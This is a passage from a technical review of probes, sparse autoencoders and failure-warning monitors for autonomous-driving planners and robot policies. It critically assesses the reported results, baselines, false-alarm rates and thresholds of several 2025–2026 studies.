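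| Measure | With autoencoder, no edit | Three sparse features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original GTRS network, without any autoencoder, scored 0.524 overall, so the edited version beat it too. The gain came mainly from staying on the road. The paper's introduction lists traffic lights among the improvements, but the traffic-light score rose by only 0.0002 and was already near its maximum.

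Motzkus and Bernhard don't mention using separate scenes to choose the three sparse features and to test removing them. If they used the same scenes for both, the gain is probably overestimated, because a search among 256 sparse features can find some whose removal helps on those scenes by chance. They also don't report a comparison with removing three random sparse features.

Such a comparison would matter here because the overall score is very sensitive to small changes in the feature vector. Inserting different top-*k* autoencoders, with no edits, produced scores from 0.418 to 0.552, a wider range than the 0.096 gain from removing the three sparse features. The highest-scoring autoencoder, which had 1,024 sparse features, improved on the original network by 0.028 even though it was meant only to reproduce the network's vectors. Adding back the reconstruction error, as Stevens and colleagues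 do, would remove this source of variation.

The three sparse features are also unlabelled. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest, based on its effect on the scores, that feature 177 may represent harmful behaviour, but they did not identify what it responds to in a scene. After the removal, the car made 16% less progress, and the examples show GTRS replacing fast, risky trajectories with more moderate ones. Other edits that favour slower trajectories might improve the score just as much. The experiment shows that these directions affect which trajectory GTRS chooses, but not that removing them corrected a specific error in how GTRS represents the road.

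### Route and speed in a single-camera planner

Gagvani and colleagues built their own planner for the purpose. It receives a front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route command (left, right or straight). The planner combines the past motion and the command into a vector of 384 numbers, then updates the vector with information from the image in four steps. It uses the final vector to generate and score 50 candidate trajectories, each five seconds long. After training on 250,000 Waymo samples, the planner chose trajectories that were on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's.

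The researchers trained an autoencoder on the final vector, with 24 of its 384 sparse features active at a time. They linked features that tended to be active in the same frames, which produced four groups containing 161 of the features. They assigned each frame to its most active group, and each group to the most common route command among its frames. The groups for straight driving, left turns and right turns matched the actual command in 98.3% of frames.

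That result is weaker than it looks. The command is one of the planner's inputs, so the groups recover something that the researchers had put into the vector. The reported accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. For these to average 98.3%, between 78% and 89% of the frames must have the command "straight", so always answering "straight" would also be right 78% to 89% of the time.

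Two groups corresponded to straight driving. In the frames that activated them most, speeds were about one standard deviation below average for one group and about one above for the other. Speed, like the command, is an input to the planner, so the groups show only that the planner's final vector retains both and that an autoencoder can separate them without labels. The four main groups persisted under a stricter threshold for linking sparse features, but a looser one merged nearly everything into a single group.

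Gagvani and colleagues recognised that the sparse features might only reflect these inputs, and tested it. They took 9,000 images and ran the planner on each with all three commands and two artificial histories, one of a stationary car and one of a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. This made it possible to divide the variance of the sparse features among the inputs:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
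|---|---|
| Command alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Command and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the command, past motion or both | 18.5% |

The image therefore has a real effect, but about two-thirds of the variance doesn't depend on it. These shares depend on the test. Each image appeared equally often with every command, whereas most commands in the recordings are "straight", so the test probably exaggerates the command's importance. It also paired images with commands and speeds that make no sense for them, such as a left turn on a road without a junction.

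More importantly, the 14.3% covers any difference between images, including brightness and the type of road, so it does not measure scene understanding. A small share of the variance can also have a large effect on the plan. For example, a sparse feature that changes only when a child runs into the road would contribute almost nothing to the variance but could still make the car brake.

Gagvani and colleagues also used the sparse features to train a small network to correct the planner's scores for its 50 candidates. This reduced the planning error by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres, compared with 2.74% using the original vector and 2.86% using a new encoder trained for the task. The differences amount to about a centimetre, and the researchers used the same validation data to decide when to stop training and to measure the result. At most, this shows that the sparse features contain useful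 information in a convenient form. The original planner might not use that information in the same way.

### Is there a sparse feature for the red light?

The image edits are the most relevant part of the study because they leave speed and route unchanged. Gagvani and colleagues used an object detector and a vision-language model to propose edits for 1,000 scenes, and an image generator to make them. They obtained 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light became red, 95 in which a red light became green, 46 with an added stop sign and 145 with an added pedestrian.

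In one example, turning the light red greatly changed a few sparse features, and the planned trajectory went from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned trajectory. The car's past motion was identical before and after each edit, so the changes in these features and plans came from the image. But the edits may have changed more of the image than intended. In one failed edit, the generator distorted the scene and deleted parked cars while adding the stop sign.

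The paper doesn't report how often a red light made the planner stop across the 193 edits. It lists edits that left the plan unchanged among its "failure modes" and averages the responses over "successful edits", so the averages may exclude those edits. If they do, the results overstate how closely the sparse features and the plan change together. Recolouring a shop sign would again be a useful control.

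The researchers increased individual sparse features one at a time and measured the effect on the plan. Feature 137, which had the best-rated control over braking, increased braking by 0.7 standard deviations at the strongest setting, and did so in all 64 scenes where they tested it. But it belongs to the group for fast straight driving, so an engineer who named it after that group would probably not have expected it to make the car brake. It may represent "moving too fast for what is ahead", but the researchers didn't test that name or any other.

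This mismatch was common. Gagvani and colleagues measured how each of 270 sparse features correlates with braking in ordinary scenes, and how braking changes when they increase the feature. The correlation and the effect had the same sign for only 56.7% of the features, where chance would give 50%. For path curvature, the signs matched for 40.3%. The strengths of the correlation and the effect were somewhat correlated for braking (0.43) and more clearly for sideways movement (0.69). Even so, the scenes in which a sparse feature is active are a poor predictor of the direction of its effect.

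Finally, the researchers compared the two kinds of experiment. They took the sparse features that responded most to an edit, such as changing a light from green to red, and checked whether each one's response matched its effect on braking. If red lights make the planner brake through these features, those that rise when the light turns red should increase braking, and those that fall should reduce it. The signs matched in 61% of cases, and the correlation was 0.172, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some sparse features that respond to the image "do not translate cleanly into braking behavior".

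Some sparse features probably both rise at a red light and increase braking. But the paper doesn't identify one and then confirm both properties on new scenes, and among hundreds of features, a few would have both by chance. In the steering tests, the researchers added up to two standard deviations of a feature's normal active values. If a red light raises the feature by only a tenth of that, its contribution to braking in normal driving may be negligible.

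The missing experiment would combine these image edits with patching by holding one candidate sparse feature at its green-light value while the planner receives the red-light image. Gagvani and colleagues already have 193 image pairs for this, and could choose the candidate on half of them and test it on the other half. Their evaluation is entirely open loop, so even a positive result would not show that the car stops at the light.

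## Can a probe warn of a driving failure?

The probes described so far predict something about the scene or the plan, such as a red light or another car's next position. A probe can also predict whether the driving network is about to make a serious mistake. The labels come from the car's record of collisions and traffic violations, so nobody has to decide in advance which objects matter. However, a high score is hard to interpret, because it means only that the current features resemble those that came shortly before earlier failures.

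### A probe for the next two seconds

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor of this kind, the Structured Representation Probe (SRP), for three frozen networks: UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer. All three have separate feature vectors, or tokens, for other road users ("actors"), for the driven car ("ego") and for parts of the map. SRP normalises each token *x* and gives it a score:

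*ℓ* = *w*·*x* + *b*

The weights *w* and the offset *b* are the same for all actor tokens, but ego tokens and map tokens each have their own. SRP then combines the scores of all *N* tokens by log-mean-exp pooling:

*g* = *τ* log[(1/*N*) Σ exp(*ℓ*ₙ/*τ*)]

The temperature *τ*, which Liang and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. A sigmoid converts *g* to a warning value between 0 and 1.

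Suppose a scene has three tokens. A parked car and a lane divider score −2 each, and a car cutting in scores 3. The plain average is −0.33, which would give a warning of 0.42. With log-mean-exp, the exponentials are 0.14, 0.14 and 20.1, their mean is 6.79, and its logarithm is 1.91. This gives a warning of 0.87, so one dangerous token is enough to raise the alarm.

Dividing by *N* keeps the score the same if every token appears twice, but extra harmless tokens still lower it. Adding 27 tokens at −2 lowers the warning for the same car cutting in to 0.44. A hazard therefore needs a higher token score to trigger the alarm in a crowded scene.

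To label the frames, Liang and colleagues had each network drive the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, and recorded collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. A frame is positive if one of these failures happens in that frame or within the next two seconds (40 frames). They used 132 routes for training, 44 for choosing settings and thresholds, and 44 for testing.

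During training, SRP also predicts the type of failure: a collision with a moving road user, a collision with a static object, or a rule violation. The alarm does not use these extra predictions, but they improve the directions that SRP learns.

### Better ranking, similar warnings

Liang and colleagues compared SRP with three monitors that don't read the network's features directly. Temporal consistency measures how much the plan and controls change from moment to moment. Task-Aware Risk and Task-Relevant Failure Detection (TRFD) evaluate the current plan against different arrangements of nearby traffic. Temporal consistency was the best of the three on most metrics.

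| Network | Monitor | AUROC | PR-AUC | Event recall | Penalised lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 0.127 | 0.505 | 0.633 s |
| DriveTransformer | SRP | 0.833 | 0.261 | 0.497 | 0.701 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 0.167 | 0.573 | 0.768 s |
| UniAD | SRP | 0.868 | 0.339 | 0.725 | 1.124 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 0.131 | 0.723 | 1.159 s |
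| VAD | SRP | 0.853 | 0.320 | 0.713 | 1.229 s |

A monitor that scores frames at random gets a PR-AUC (area under the precision-recall curve) equal to the share of positive frames. On DriveTransformer that share is probably about 8%, because TRFD ranked frames no better than chance there (AUROC 0.496) and had a PR-AUC of 0.080. SRP's PR-AUC of 0.261 is about three times as high.

Event recall is the share of failures with at least one alert in the two seconds beforehand. Penalised lead time is the average time from the first such alert to the failure, with missed failures counted as zero. Both measures use a threshold that allows alerts on at most 5% of negative frames.

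SRP ranks frames better than the other monitors on all three networks, but it doesn't always catch more failures. On DriveTransformer, its event recall is practically the same as that of temporal consistency. Only the first failure on each route counts, so the test set contains at most 44 failures, and the difference between the two recalls (0.497 and 0.505) is less than one failure.

When SRP catches a failure on DriveTransformer, it warns 1.4 seconds ahead on average (0.701 divided by 0.497). A car at 50 km/h that began braking at 4 metres per second squared when the warning came would still hit a stationary obstacle, but at about 22 km/h.

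The comparison also favors SRP because it was trained on labelled failures from 132 routes, while the other monitors, as Liang and colleagues describe them, calculate risk by a fixed procedure. A fairer comparison would include a second probe trained on the same labels but given only the network's outputs.

### How often the alarm would sound

At 20 frames a second, a minute of driving has 1,200 frames. If none of them precedes a failure, a probe with a 5% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag 60, or three seconds' worth. If those frames came in half-second bursts, there would be six false alerts a minute, far too many for a system that brakes at each one.

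Most alerts would also be false. At this threshold, SRP flags 30% of DriveTransformer's positive frames. If 8% of frames are positive, about a third of the flagged frames are true positives. Some of the false alerts may be early, since an alert 2.5 seconds before a crash counts as false.

Event recall is hard to judge at such a high alert rate. A monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would flag at least one of the 40 frames before a failure 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Its penalised lead time would be 1.17 seconds, better than SRP's on two of the three networks. Real monitors score lower because their alerts come in clusters. Judging whether an event recall of 50% or 70% is good requires the number of separate alerts, but Liang and colleagues measure only the share of frames flagged.

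Another weakness of the 5% threshold is that the researchers set it using the test frames themselves, while a car on the road needs a threshold fixed in advance. They therefore tested SRP, without retraining it, on 220 new Bench2Drive routes and 20 routes from the CARLA Leaderboard, using the thresholds from the original validation routes. The frames per minute below are calculated from the reported false-alarm rates.

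| Routes | Network | False-alarm rate | False-alert frames per minute | Event recall | Penalised lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Bench2Drive | DriveTransformer | 6.36% | 76 | 0.723 | 1.157 s |
| New Bench2Drive | UniAD | 5.53% | 66 | 0.719 | 1.181 s |
| New Bench2Drive | VAD | 2.66% | 32 | 0.690 | 1.073 s |
| CARLA Leaderboard | DriveTransformer | 2.88% | 35 | 0.684 | 1.079 s |
| CARLA Leaderboard | UniAD | 5.56% | 67 | 0.500 | 0.728 s |
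| CARLA Leaderboard | VAD | 2.78% | 33 | 0.647 | 1.159 s |

The thresholds transfer fairly well and AUROC stays between 0.769 and 0.923, so SRP has not just memorised the original routes. But all of these routes are in the same simulator.

SRP adds little to the driving network's running time. It has between about 800 and 2,300 weights and takes 1.9 to 6.5 milliseconds per step on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, which is 0.2% to 2.7% of the time the driving network needs. Based on these figures, UniAD itself takes about 0.9 seconds per step. A simulation can be paused until the network finishes, but on the road that delay would use up most of the warning time.

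### Danger ahead, or an unsteady plan?

To find out what SRP relies on, Liang and colleagues deleted one kind of token at a time from the trained DriveTransformer probe and tested it on the new Bench2Drive routes. Without ego tokens, PR-AUC fell from 0.363 to 0.217 and event recall from 0.681 to 0.411. PR-AUC fell less without actor tokens, to 0.336, and hardly changed without map tokens (0.366).

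Ego tokens encode the car's motion and its intended manoeuvre. SRP may therefore respond mainly to how the car is driving, such as high speed or a plan that keeps changing, rather than to the pedestrian or vehicle the car is about to hit. Jeon and colleagues' collision analysis is consistent with this possibility, since their probes located the other vehicle only in the last second before impact.

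The deletion test probably exaggerates how much a warning depends on ego tokens. A new probe trained without them had a PR-AUC of 0.229 on the original test routes, compared with 0.261 for the full probe. A probe with only ego tokens scored 0.245, and one with only actor tokens scored 0.239. Much of the useful information is therefore available from more than one kind of token. These networks mix information between tokens before SRP reads them, so an actor token may encode something about the driven car's speed, and an ego token may encode the hazard.

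The obvious control is the ego-status baseline. For failure prediction, it should also include the planned trajectory, which is available to any monitor. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) reports this control for VAD on nuScenes recordings. One probe used 512 of VAD's internal planning features. The other used 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the driving command and the six planned waypoints. The table shows the AUROC for four kinds of failure.

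| Failure to predict | Planning features | Motion, command and plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Plan more than 1 m to the side of that path after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Plan touches the road boundary where the human driver's path did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Plan passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |

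Adding the planning features to the 24 numbers never produced a clear improvement. The first two rows are partly circular, because the label depends on the planned trajectory, which the second probe receives as input. The other two rows are a stricter test, because their labels also depend on the road boundary or the true positions of other road users, which the second probe doesn't receive.

The result also depends on using a strong enough baseline. With a label that added collisions to the 2-metre rule, the planning features scored 0.844, higher than motion and command (0.753) or the plan and command (0.815), but lower than all three together (0.900). Researchers who tried only one of the weaker baselines would have concluded that the internal features were needed.

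Advani and colleagues' finding doesn't refute SRP. The failures they study are mostly disagreements with a human driver in open loop, whereas SRP predicts collisions and violations in closed loop. But VAD is one of SRP's three networks, and no one appears to have tested whether SRP improves a trained monitor that already has the car's motion and plan.

Liang and colleagues don't claim that SRP's directions cause failures, and they note that showing this would require interventions. For example, an engineer could shift the ego tokens along SRP's direction and check whether the car drives more dangerously. If it doesn't, the direction only correlates with failures, but it can still be a good warning of them.

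### A warning can help when the policy ignores the hazard

A probe can warn of a failure whether or not the policy uses the information the probe reads, because a separate system can act on the warning. For most of the probes in earlier sections, the main question was whether the policy uses that information. Suppose a network's features clearly encode a pedestrian in the road, but its planner ignores this information. A probe trained on earlier collisions can learn that the pattern is dangerous and trigger the brakes. Information that the policy ignores may even be the most useful to a monitor, because there are few failures to predict when the policy already responds well to a hazard.

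In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested RiskMonitor, which estimates the risk that a frozen planner's chosen path leads to a collision. If the risk is high, the car brakes to a standstill. RiskMonitor reads the tokens from which the planner computes its own path and the paths of other road users. A second version also receives the distances between these predicted paths.

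In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that builds dangerous situations from real recordings, UniAD had a collision rate of 63.9% on its own, 26.5% with the version that reads only tokens, and 23.7% with the version that also uses distances. UniAD's weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from acting on information that its planner had failed to turn into a safe plan.

These scenes favour a monitor that brakes, because about half of the samples lead to a collision. In ordinary nuScenes recordings, when the version with distances caught half of the dangerous plans, its precision was only 46.5% to 63.1%, depending on the planner. A car that stopped dead at all of these alarms would stop needlessly at roughly half of them, which is itself dangerous in traffic.

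The same warning could precede a perception failure or a planning failure, and an engineer needs to know which one occurred to repair the network. If the features don't encode the pedestrian, the fault is in perception. If they do but the planner doesn't use that information, the planner needs more training.

### Warnings from robot policies

Similar probes exist for robot arms whose policies turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to detect failures from the features of such policies, using successful and failed attempts at several tasks. On tasks not used in training, the best version of this detector averaged an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

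*SAFE* also sets the threshold in a better way. It uses scores from successful attempts to calculate a limit for each moment of the task, so that no more than a chosen share of successful attempts should ever trigger an alarm. For driving, "at most one false alarm in 20 trips" would be much more informative than "5% of frames". The guarantee assumes that new attempts resemble those used for calibration. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies what to do when conditions change.

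A probe with a high AUROC can still give frequent false alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) hid part of the camera image from OpenVLA, a widely used robot policy, and trained a linear probe to recognise the steps just before a failure. The probe had an AUROC of 0.972, though the training and test attempts shared the same tasks and starting positions. With a shaking camera instead, the AUROC was 0.689. With normal images, the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 such attempts.

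A warning may also come before a failure but too late to prevent it. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) restored saved simulator states from failed attempts and let OpenVLA try again from each. They define the point of no return as the moment after which OpenVLA succeeds at most 10% of the time. Before that point, their probe had an AUROC of 0.71. A low threshold flagged 88% of failures in time but also 64% of successful attempts, while a high threshold flagged 33% of failures in time and 14% of successful attempts.

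SRP measures lead time up to the collision, so it includes warnings that come too late to help. A driving version of the robot test would restore the simulator at the moment of each alert, brake fully, and count the warning only if the car then avoids the collision.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) both predicted failures from a policy's internal features and tested whether the policy used those features. They trained sparse autoencoders on robot policies and named features such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, a monitor for the policy π0.5 that used only named features had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used all the activations, and it raised half as many false alarms.

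They then held single features at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 motion features in OpenVLA, this made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In π0.5, the arm moved along the right axis but in the opposite direction. So these features affect the policies' actions, which no one has shown for SRP's directions, but this doesn't prove that they caused the failures. A language model diagnosing failures from the named features identified the right type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

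On a physical robot, the named-feature monitor had an AUROC of 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, with margins of error that included chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to having few frames of failure to learn from, because the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds. Tests on real roads would have the same problem, because a safety driver takes over before a crash.
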